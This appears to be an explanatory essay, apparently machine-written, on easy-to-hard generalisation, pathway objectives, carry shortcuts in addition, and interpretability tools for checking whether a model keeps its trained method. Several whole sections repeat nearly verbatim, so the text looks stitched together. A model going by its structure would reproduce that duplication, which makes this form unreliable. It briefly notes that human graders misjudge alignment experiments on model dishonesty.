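# Training a model's internal method on tasks people understand and relying on it for harder ones

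## Training the method where people know it

Most neural networks learn from answers alone. A training program compares the network's output on each problem with the correct output and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce the error. This procedure doesn't constrain the pathway, the chain of internal computations from the evidence in the input to the answer, as long as the answers on the training problems are right.

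A pathway objective adds to the training loss a term that scores the intermediate computation too. In its simplest form the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_t d(h_t, s_t)$$

where $h_t$ is what the network's internal state encodes at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state that a reference method would have reached by then, $d$ measures the mismatch, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applied a loss of this sort to hidden states at each pass through a repeated block, and *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) took its targets from the recorded steps of the ordinary sorting algorithm.

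Someone has to supply the targets $s_t$. Any textbook will do for insertion sort, but nobody can write the targets down for the problems where people would most like a machine's help. Being able to check an answer isn't enough, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line and still have no recipe for finding one. So a task counts as human-understood here only if people can state the correct method.

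One proposal works around the gap by first training the model on tasks whose method people can state in full. A pathway objective rewards the model for computing by that method as well as for being right. Researchers then give the model harder tasks and rely on the method carrying over. All of this happens in training, unlike the correction of a finished model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs). *Search-G1* (2026) makes much the same distinction between internal signals used as training rewards and methods for a fixed model.

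Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) discuss a closely related proposal in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is about AI agents that do safety research. Much of that research depends on judgements that human graders get systematically wrong, such as whether an experiment would reveal that a model is behaving dishonestly, so training on the graders' approval teaches the agents the wrong thing. One alternative is to train on an easier proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, and trust the skill to transfer. But they point out that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. People must either learn to predict generalisation well enough to do without the evaluation, or get better at evaluating.

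Training a model to use a known method on easy tasks can give people a reason to believe its answers on hard tasks, even if no one checks those answers. Developers who train a model this way are predicting that it will run the same computation on the hard tasks, and the reason holds only if it does.

### What "harder" can mean

Easy-to-hard generalization, or easy-to-hard transfer, is success on harder instances after training only on easier ones. Researchers use "harder" to mean at least three different things, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

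Often it means more steps of the same method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) defines the term this way, with training on three-step planning and testing on five-step planning as its example. *DART* (2026) makes mazes larger, so that the shortest way out is longer, or blanks out more of a Sudoku grid. Where the extra difficulty comes from a longer input or more rounds of one procedure, the usual name is length generalization; Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on ten-digit addition and testing on twenty-digit addition. This is the friendliest case for the proposal, because the method people taught already covers the hard instances, and a patient person could work them by hand. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A sparse enough Sudoku stops yielding to simple elimination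 and needs trial and backtracking, which is a different method.)

"Harder" can also mean that an item is rated more difficult, either by people or based on how often other models fail it. The rating doesn't show what method the item requires, because a question may be rated hard for taking twenty steps or for depending on an obscure fact. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared training and testing across graded levels. It found limited gains from training on easy items and testing on hard ones, or the reverse, and transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On ARC, one of its benchmarks, there was almost no transfer.

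A problem can also be harder because the old method no longer works well. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built mathematics problems that separate this kind of difficulty from size. Counting the rectangles in a regular dodecagon is a bigger version of counting them in a regular octagon. Other pairs of problems call for different strategies. To count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, one can sort the words by their number of c's. With $n-1$ copies of each of three letters and words of length $n$, this casework grows with $n$. It is shorter to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout, which leaves $3^n - 3$. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen family, performance improved notably on bigger versions of familiar problems but little or not at all on problems that called for a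 new strategy.

### Two ways of adding that agree below 100

Even the friendliest case has a trap in it, and addition is enough to show it. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$. Full carrying starts with $c_0 = 0$ and sets

$$c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A cheaper rule uses only the one column to the right and ignores whatever may arrive from further along:

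$$\hat{c}_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Suppose a model is trained to add pairs of two-digit numbers whose sum is below 100. The only possible carry is from the units to the tens, and nothing carries into the units, so the two formulas give identical results. There are 3,240 such problems, counting 12 + 34 and 34 + 12 separately, and both formulas score 100% on them. A pathway objective that scored the carries would not separate the formulas either, because easy data cannot distinguish the intended method from one that differs only on harder problems.

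Full carrying and the one-column rule give different answers for 445 + 257. With full carrying, 5 + 7 = 12 leaves a 2 and carries 1; the tens make 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, leaving a 0 and carrying 1; and the hundreds make 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 702. Under the one-column rule, the tens digit is still 0, but the hundreds column gets no carry because 4 + 5 = 9 is less than 10, so the answer is 602.

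The one-column rule is a shortcut, meaning a computation that gives right answers on the training range without using the intended method. On three-digit sums below 1,000, it differs from proper carrying only when the tens digits add to 9 and the units carry, which happens in 12,600 of 320,400 problems. The shortcut would therefore score about 96% on a random test, and most people would read that as successful transfer. On random twenty-digit numbers it scores roughly 40%, about the same as a model that carries properly but makes random errors in 4.5% of columns.

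Trained networks do behave like this. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the architecture behind language models) on addition. It had low loss on sums like 45 + 55 but high loss on 445 + 555, where a carry has to run through several columns. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report that the earlier model answers 555 + 446 with 0901, as the one-column rule would, instead of 1001. At twenty digits, *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found almost all failures in sums with at least three carries, two of them consecutive, which is consistent with a shortcut of this kind but doesn't prove it.

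Richer training data can remove the shortcut. Quirke, Neo and Barez added extra carry cascades to the training set, and 29 of their 46 small models for addition, subtraction or both then got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose a similar condition for length generalization, that the data be varied enough that no program shorter than the correct one fits the training range but fails outside it. Two-digit sums below 100 do not meet this condition. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about behaviour, though, and they mostly leave what the networks learn internally to later work.

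Pretrained language models show a messier version. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write numbers digit by digit from the left. When the tens digits alone determined the carry, both models got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens digits added to 9, accuracy fell to between 71% and 86%. The errors included sums like 256 + 142, where there is no carry and the simple rule above would be right. Baeumel and colleagues therefore propose a rule that guesses at random whenever the digits add to 9. That rule would score 50% on those sums, and the models do clearly better, so it can't fully explain their answers. They also compare the rule's predicted overall accuracy of 97.4% with the models' 95 to 98%. I would give that match much less weight than which sums the models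 get wrong, because the prediction treats all 19 possible digit sums as equally common. In fact 9 is the most common, occurring in one digit pair in ten, and the proper weighting gives about 95%.

### Four outcomes on the hard problems

Suppose training has taught a model to use full carrying on two-digit sums. On three-digit sums, the model may still use the same mechanism (persistence) or a different one (replacement), and in either case its answer may be right or wrong.

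| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The model carries through both columns of 445 + 257 and gets 702. | The model carries, slips in the tens column, and gets 712. |
| Replacement | The one-column rule has taken over. On 445 + 232 it gives 677, which is right. | The one-column rule has taken over. On 445 + 257 it gives 602. |

An accuracy score gives only the column totals of this table, so it doesn't show which row a model is in, and the rows call for different responses. A model that carries but makes a mistake may need only more precision or more steps. A model whose method has been replaced can keep a high score until it meets the kind of problem on which the replacement fails, and nobody will notice the failure if nobody can check the answers. The replacement might be a better method, but whatever people verified about the old one no longer applies. Persistence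 is also good only if the model learned the intended mechanism on the easy tasks. A model that learned the one-column rule from the start keeps using it and reaches 602.

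## Training the method where people know it

Most neural networks learn from answers alone. A training program compares the network's output on each problem with the correct output and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to reduce the error. The chain of internal computations that leads from the evidence in the input to the answer is called the pathway. Training doesn't constrain it, so any pathway that yields right answers on the training problems does equally well.

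A pathway objective adds to the training loss a term that scores the intermediate computation too. In its simplest form the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_t d(h_t, s_t)$$

where $h_t$ is what the network's internal state encodes at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state that a reference method would have reached by then, $d$ measures the mismatch, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applied a loss of this sort to hidden states at each pass through a repeated block, and *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) took its targets from the recorded steps of the ordinary sorting algorithm.

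Somebody has to supply the targets $s_t$. For insertion sort, they can be worked out from any textbook, but nobody can write them down for the problems where people would most like a machine's help. Being able to check an answer is not enough, because a mathematician can check a proof line by line and still have no method for finding one. So a task counts as human-understood only if people can state the correct method.

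One proposal works around the gap in three steps. Researchers first choose tasks whose method people can state in full. They then train the model on those tasks with a pathway objective, which rewards it for computing the answer by that method as well as for getting it right. Finally, they give it harder tasks and rely on the method carrying over. All of this happens in training, unlike correcting a finished model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs). *Search-G1* (2026) makes a similar distinction between internal signals used as training rewards and methods for a fixed model.

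In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) discuss a similar proposal for AI agents that do safety research. Much of that research depends on judgements that human graders get wrong in systematic ways, for instance whether an experiment would reveal that a model is behaving dishonestly, so the graders' approval is an unreliable training signal. One alternative is to train on an easier proxy, such as predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, and to trust the skill to transfer. They point out that people can't directly measure transfer to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it. People would need either to predict generalisation well enough to do without that evaluation or to get better at evaluating.

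Training a model's internal method on easy tasks relies on the prediction that the model will keep using that method on hard ones. If a known method produced the answers to the easy tasks, and the same computation still runs on the hard tasks, people have a reason to believe the hard tasks' answers without checking them.

### What "harder" can mean

A model shows easy-to-hard transfer, also called easy-to-hard generalization, when it succeeds on harder instances after training only on easier ones. Researchers use "harder" in at least three different senses, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others.

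Often it means more steps of the same method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) defines the term this way, with training on three-step planning and testing on five-step planning as its example. *DART* (2026) makes mazes larger, so that the shortest way out is longer, or blanks out more of a Sudoku grid. Where the extra difficulty comes from a longer input or more rounds of one procedure, the usual name is length generalization; Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on ten-digit addition and testing on twenty-digit addition. This is the friendliest case for the proposal, because the method people taught already covers the hard instances, and a patient person could work them by hand. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A sparse enough Sudoku stops yielding to simple elimination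 and needs trial and backtracking, which is a different method.)

"Harder" can also mean that an item has a higher difficulty rating, from people or from the failure rates of other models. A rating doesn't show what method a question requires, because a question may be rated hard when it takes twenty steps or when it depends on an obscure fact. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared training and testing across graded levels. It found limited gains from training on easy items and testing on hard ones, and from the reverse, with weaker transfer as the gap in difficulty grew. On ARC, one of its benchmarks, there was almost no transfer.

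A problem can also be harder because the old method no longer works. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems that separate this kind of difficulty from mere size. Counting rectangles in a regular dodecagon is the same task as counting them in a regular octagon, only bigger. Two word-counting problems show a change of method. To count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, one can sort the words by their number of c's. If there are instead $n-1$ copies of each of three letters and the words have length $n$, this casework grows with $n$. A shorter method is to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter throughout, which leaves $3^n - 3$. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen family, performance improved notably on bigger versions of familiar problems and little or not at all on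 problems that needed a new strategy.

### Two ways of adding that agree below 100

Even the friendliest case has a trap in it, and addition is enough to show it. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits in column $i$. Full carrying starts with $c_0 = 0$ and sets

$$c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

A cheaper rule uses only the one column to the right and ignores whatever may arrive from further along:

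$$\hat{c}_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } a_i + b_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

When a model is trained to add pairs of two-digit numbers whose sum is below 100, the only possible carry is from the units to the tens. Nothing carries into the units, so the two formulas give identical results. There are 3,240 such problems, counting 12 + 34 and 34 + 12 separately, and both rules score 100% on them. A pathway objective that scored the carries would not separate the rules either, because easy data cannot identify the intended method beyond the range it covers.

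The two rules give different answers for 445 + 257. With full carrying, the ones make 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves a 2 and carries 1. The tens make 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which leaves a 0 and carries 1. The hundreds make 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 702. Under the one-column rule, the tens digit is still 0, but the hundreds column gets no carry because 4 + 5 = 9 is less than 10, so the answer is 602.

The one-column rule is a shortcut, meaning a computation that gives right answers on the training range without using the intended method. On three-digit sums below 1,000, it differs from proper carrying only when the tens digits add to 9 and the units carry, which happens in 12,600 of 320,400 problems. It would therefore score about 96% on a random test of these sums, and most people would read that as successful transfer. On random twenty-digit numbers it scores roughly 40%, about the same as a model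 that carries properly but makes random errors in 4.5% of columns.

Trained networks do behave like this. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the architecture behind language models) on addition. Its loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 but high on 445 + 555, where a carry has to run through several columns. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that this model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, the same error the one-column rule produces. For twenty-digit sums, *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) found that almost all failures were on sums with at least three carries, two of them consecutive, which fits a shortcut of this kind but doesn't prove it.

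Richer training data can remove the shortcut. Quirke and colleagues added extra carry cascades to the training set, and 29 of their 46 small models for addition, subtraction or both then got fewer than ten questions in a million wrong. This resembles a condition that Zhou and colleagues propose for length generalization: the data should be varied enough that no program shorter than the correct one fits the training range but fails outside it. Two-digit sums below 100 do not meet this condition. However, the conjecture is about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues mostly leave the question of what the networks have learned internally to later work.

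Pretrained language models show a messier version. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write numbers digit by digit from the left. When the tens column alone determined the carry, both models got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens digits added to 9, accuracy fell to between 71% and 86%. The errors included sums like 256 + 142, where there is no carry and the one-column rule would be right. The paper's formal rule is to guess at random whenever the digits add to 9, which would give 50% accuracy on those sums. The models do clearly better, so the rule can't fully explain their results. The paper also compares the rule's predicted overall accuracy of 97.4% with the models' 95 to 98%, but this match is much weaker evidence than the pattern of errors. The prediction treats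 all 19 possible digit sums as equally common, when 9 is the most common (one digit pair in ten), and the correct weighting gives about 95%.

### Four outcomes on the hard problems

Suppose training succeeds and a model uses full carrying on two-digit sums. On three-digit sums, it may still use the same mechanism (persistence) or have switched to another (replacement), and in either case its answer may be right or wrong.

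| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The model carries through both columns of 445 + 257 and gets 702. | The model carries, slips in the tens column, and gets 712. |
| Replacement | The one-column rule has taken over. On 445 + 232 it gives 677, which is right. | The one-column rule has taken over. On 445 + 257 it gives 602. |

An accuracy score gives the column totals of this table but doesn't distinguish between the rows, which call for different responses. A model that still carries but makes a slip may need only more precision or more steps. A model that has switched methods can keep a high score until it meets the kind of problem on which the new method fails, and nobody will notice the failure on tasks that nobody can check. Even if the new method is better, what people verified about the old one no longer applies. Persistence is good only if the model learned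 the intended method on the easy tasks, because a model that learned the one-column rule from the start will still be using it when it answers 602.

Right answers that did not come from the stated method are easy to find. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave language models an explicit recursive rule for addition and asked them to write out every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of states. (This checks written working, not internals, and some of the mismatches may be copying slips.)

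*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) gives a cleaner example. Its networks judge whether one point in a graph connects to another, and information can travel only one link per step. After a single step, one network was right on roughly 65 to 70% of twelve-link paths, before any information about the far end could have reached it. It was probably guessing from cues such as how dense the graph was. Its training scored the final answer at every step, which rewarded early guessing. Scoring intermediate steps helps only if the target at each step is something the method could have produced by then.

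### Looking inside

Researchers often use three tools to tell the rows of the table apart. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means overwriting everything outside it, for example with average values, and checking whether the behaviour remains. Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 nodes in a five-digit addition model and retained 94% of the baseline accuracy, whereas a random set of 48 nodes retained none. A harsher form of ablation reduced the 94% to 62%, so the result depends partly on the method of overwriting. A circuit that accounts for the model's behaviour on one set of problems also may not account for it on another.

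A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's activations. Baeumel and colleagues probed Mistral and Gemma as the models produced the hundreds digit of an answer. The probes recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time and the tens digit notably more often, as expected if the models use only one column of lookahead. A successful probe shows that the quantity is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A linear probe can also miss a quantity that the network encodes in some other form, so failure doesn't prove that the quantity is absent.

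An interchange intervention does test whether a network uses part of its internal state in the way a hypothesised method says. One runs the network on a source input, copies a chosen piece of its internal state into a run on a different base input, and compares the resulting answer with the one the hypothesised method would give after the same swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also turns this procedure into a training loss, and illustrates it with a tiny network that computes logical AND. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but only 81.25% of the swaps give the answer predicted by the hypothesis that each of its two hidden units stands for one input. The others fail because each unit also carries a little of the other input. One holds 0.45 of the first input plus 0.05 of the second, the other holds 0.05 of the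 first plus 0.5 of the second, and the network answers "true" only if the total exceeds 1. Suppose the first unit's value is copied from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true). Under the hypothesis both units now stand for "true", so the answer should be "true", but the total is 0.95 and the network answers "false".

The method requires a hypothesis and a location in the network to test, and a swap can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, but it can distinguish the two ways of adding. Suppose researchers think they have found where a model stores the carry into the hundreds column. The base problem is 421 + 257 = 678, which has no carry. Copying in the stored value from 465 + 257, where the tens make 11, should change the answer to 778 under either rule. Copying in the value from 445 + 257 should give 778 if the model carries in full, but leave 678 if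 it uses the one-column rule. No swap can distinguish the rules on two-digit sums below 100, because both rules give the same carry for every problem.

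## Language models trained on easy questions with answers only

The simplest attempt at easy-to-hard transfer is to train a language model to answer easy questions correctly, with no pathway objective to supervise its internal method, and then test it on hard questions. Supervising the method takes extra work, so it is only worthwhile if it beats this baseline. In early 2024, two groups reported that the baseline was already surprisingly good.

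### How much of the gap easy questions close

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on hard questions after training them on easy questions, on hard questions, or not at all. The questions came from four collections. ARC contains American school science questions from grades 3 to 8. They took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes/no trivia questions that require several facts.

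They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (such as recalling a fact or analysing a situation), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how badly a group of smaller models predicted the right answer. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but accuracy fell as difficulty rose on nearly all of them.

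The main model was Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023 that had learned only to continue text. Hase and colleagues trained it in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which changes no weights; they fitted a linear classifier to the model's frozen activations; or they fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 160 examples. (They call all three "finetuning".) Then they computed

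$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

where each term is accuracy on the hard test questions after that kind of training. A model that scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones has recovered 80% of the gap.

With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered between 70% and 100% on all six human measures. The figure fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, it was 97% with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

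These estimates are imprecise because the ratio divides by a gap that is often only a few points. The 95% interval is −21% to 165% for StrategyQA's estimate of 72%, and 38% to 156% for MMLU's estimate of 97%. The estimate for ARC split by school grade is much more precise, at 96% plus or minus 10 points. ARC and MMLU are also clearer examples of training on answers alone, since most of the GSM8K and StrategyQA runs used examples with written reasoning.

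The easy examples probably taught the model little. On GSM8K as a whole, putting eight solved problems in the prompt raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%, and eight word problems are too few to teach arithmetic. Hase and colleagues think the examples elicited knowledge the model already had, and they explicitly don't claim to have taught it new skills. They also tried trivial questions in the same format as the test. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so they concluded that the model was not only learning the format. They could not rule out that the test questions were in Llama-2's original training data, in which case some of the apparent transfer would be memorization.

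### Scoring solutions instead of writing them

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024; not the *OMEGA* group) asked whether a model that judges solutions transfers better than one that writes them. They used MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. Their models came from the Llemma family, which had extra training on mathematical text.

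Solvers fine-tuned only on easy problems did almost as well overall as those fine-tuned on all levels. With 7-billion-parameter models, the easy-trained solver got 19.8% of the 500 test problems right, against 20.6% for the one trained on all levels. On the hard problems alone, the easy-trained solver scored higher, 12.2% against 9.9%. The percentages imply about 262 hard problems in the test, so the difference is 32 right answers against 26, which is too small to be reliable. With better training solutions and a 34-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on all levels gave 35.4% overall, against 32.2% for fine-tuning on easy problems.

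The judges were reward models, which take a candidate solution and return a score. Sun and colleagues trained them on easy problems too, then had a solver write many solutions to each test problem and weighted each solution's vote by its score. Weighted voting improved on a plain majority vote more on hard problems than on easy ones, which is their main evidence that judging transfers better than solving. The 34-billion-parameter solver reached 46.0% with plain voting over 256 solutions and 52.5% with weighted voting over 1,024, though some of that difference may come from the extra solutions. Reward models trained on easy problems also helped with programming. Using one to choose the best of 16 programs raised the share of fully correct programs from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview-level problems, and from 1% to 3% on competition problems.

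When they used the reward model to train the solver further by reinforcement learning, the results on hard problems were much weaker. The 7-billion-parameter solver rose from 19.8% to 29.4% overall, but nearly all of the gain was on easy problems, where its score rose from 28.2% to 45.4%. On hard problems it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven more right answers. That was still better than reinforcement learning with the correct final answers to problems at every level, which left the solver at 10.7% on the hard ones. The solver started out getting only about one in eight hard problems right, so it would seldom have earned a reward on them, which may be why the hard answers helped so little.

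Most of these reward models learned from labels on each step of a solution, which give more information than final answers alone. But reward models that learned only whether the final answer was right did about as well at re-ranking. Sun and colleagues found that the scores from these answer-trained models agreed more closely with the scores from step-trained models than with the correctness of the final answer, which they were trained to predict. It may be easier to learn what a sound step looks like than to work out the answer and compare. This hints that answer-only training can sometimes produce something like attention to method, though the evidence comes from comparing scores, not from examining the models' computation.

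### Ranking questions by which models fail them

Both groups relied mainly on human ideas of difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues at Brown and Harvard took another route in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, which they released in November 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They borrowed item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to grade test questions, and put language models in the place of the students. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

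$$P(r_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. A fitting program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers.

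The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of test results, and covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. Kordi and colleagues scored the questions in six datasets this way: ARC, GSM8K, the level 5 problems from MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Refitting on a random quarter of the models barely changed the order of the questions. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, also did worse on the questions with higher scores.

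They sorted each dataset by difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins, which gave about 1,200 questions per bin in MMLU-Pro but only about 76 in MuSR. The bins depend only on the order of the questions. When every language model answers every question, the Rasch model orders questions by how many language models got each one wrong, so a "hard" question here is roughly one that most of them fail.

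Kordi and colleagues then took seven instruction-tuned models (already trained to follow requests) from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each bin, tested that copy on the other nine bins, and subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning.

Models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. After training on the easiest MMLU-Pro bin, Qwen2.5-14B improved on the easier bins, but the benefit faded from about the middle of the difficulty range. Training on a much easier or harder bin could leave a model less accurate than no training at all. On BBH, for example, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer in the Qwen models and hardly any in the Llama models.

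A model can score below the untrained baseline for reasons other than a mismatch in difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first fine-tuned on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model got significantly worse, and they had to replace the solutions with correct ones written by the models themselves. The finding that nearby bins do best is better evidence of a difficulty effect than the drops are, because a harmful style of training data would not by itself explain it.

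### Reinforcement learning on one level at a time

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct final answer without giving the model any text to imitate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* to train two Qwen2.5 models on a single level of difficulty, then tested them on all levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (level 1) to reasoning from axioms (level 5). They report that models trained on hard levels kept their accuracy on easy problems, while models trained on easy levels did not generalise to harder problems.

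Their own figures for level 5 problems are more mixed than that. They measured accuracy on a balanced test, where the scores imply 40 problems per level, and on the problems used to train the level 5 models, apparently 200 of them.

| Training | 3B model, balanced test | 3B model, larger set | 7B model, balanced test | 7B model, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
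| Level 1 | 32.5% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Level 2 | 35.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 54.0% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Level 5 | 47.5% | 46.5% (seen in training) | 52.5% | 64.0% (seen in training) |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the failure with the 3-billion-parameter model trained on level 1, which scored 97.5% on level 1 and only 32.5% on level 5. But the untrained model scored 92.5% and 22.5%, so most of that drop is because level 5 is harder. Level 1 training raised the level 5 score on the balanced test by ten points, but that is only four problems, and the gain disappears on the larger set. They also picked each model's best version by its overall score on the balanced test, which inflates every trained model's score there. The clearest evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter model on the larger set. Level 1 training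 did not improve its level 5 score, and the gain grew as the training level rose. This is roughly the pattern Kordi and colleagues found with fine-tuning.

### How the findings can conflict

The dispute goes beyond these four papers. Kordi and colleagues also cite Pikus and colleagues (2025), who got the best results from reinforcement learning on the hardest examples, and Ding and colleagues (2024), who got the best results when training and test difficulty matched.

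The results conflict partly because the two groups made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues divided the benefit of easy training by the benefit of hard training, whereas Kordi and colleagues subtracted the model's score without training from its score after training. If a model scores 80% untrained and 81% after either kind of training, the first method gives full recovery and the second gives almost no gain. Something like this may explain why, on ARC, easy examples worked as well as hard ones for Llama-2, while training Qwen2.5-14B on one difficulty bin didn't help it much on any other.

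The gap in difficulty between training and test questions matters too. High school and college are adjacent levels, while a ten-bin scale can put training and test questions much further apart. When Hase and colleagues widened their own gap by training on third-grade questions, recovery dropped to 57%, so the two studies agree that a wider gap lowers performance.

Kordi and colleagues put more weight on the difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. If many of the questions that people call hard are easy for models, then an "easy" and a "hard" training set are similarly difficult for the model, and training on one should work about as well as training on the other. This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also split questions by the errors of smaller models and still found high recovery.

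Another likely factor is how much skill each model already showed before this training. Llama-2-70B was a raw text predictor, so a few examples of any difficulty could bring out abilities it wasn't using. The instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama 3 models already answered questions well, so further gains had to come from something new, and training on bare answers can even keep them from using what they know. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on MATH questions paired only with answers, and its score fell from 68.8% to 23.6%, presumably because it stopped writing out its working. If this explanation is right, easy data is much better for eliciting a skill than for teaching one. None of the four studies tested this directly, for instance by giving a raw model and its instruction-tuned version the same bins.

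### Choosing training tasks by human understanding

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with human measures such as school grade, length and number of steps. Most rank correlations were below 0.3 in size, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in GSM8K. The number of steps in MATH had a correlation of −0.08, but all the MATH problems came from the top human difficulty level, which leaves less room for a relation to appear. A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest bin, and both Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a river dam can do was in the easiest bin.

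This complicates a plan to train on tasks people understand and rely on transfer to harder ones. In these experiments, the gap in model difficulty between training and test tasks predicted transfer, and people can't judge that gap by how hard the tasks seem to them. They can't calculate it for the hardest tasks either, because the Rasch model requires data on which answers were right.

The weak correlation doesn't rule out the plan. Tasks that people understand may still vary widely in how hard they are for the model, and Kordi and colleagues recommend training data with a wide range of difficulty. School grade also doesn't measure whether people can state a method for a task. People can set out the steps for adding two twenty-digit numbers, for example, even if many models get the sum wrong. A developer could therefore choose tasks with known methods, then use model failure rates to make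 sure that some are hard for the model.

None of the four groups examined how their models reached the answers to the hard questions. Hase and colleagues came closest, using linear classifiers (in effect, probes) to pick answers from the model's internal activations. They suggest that easy examples may lead a model to rely on an internal representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty, but they did not test this. All the other results are scores on answers alone.

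## Training on scratchpads of written working

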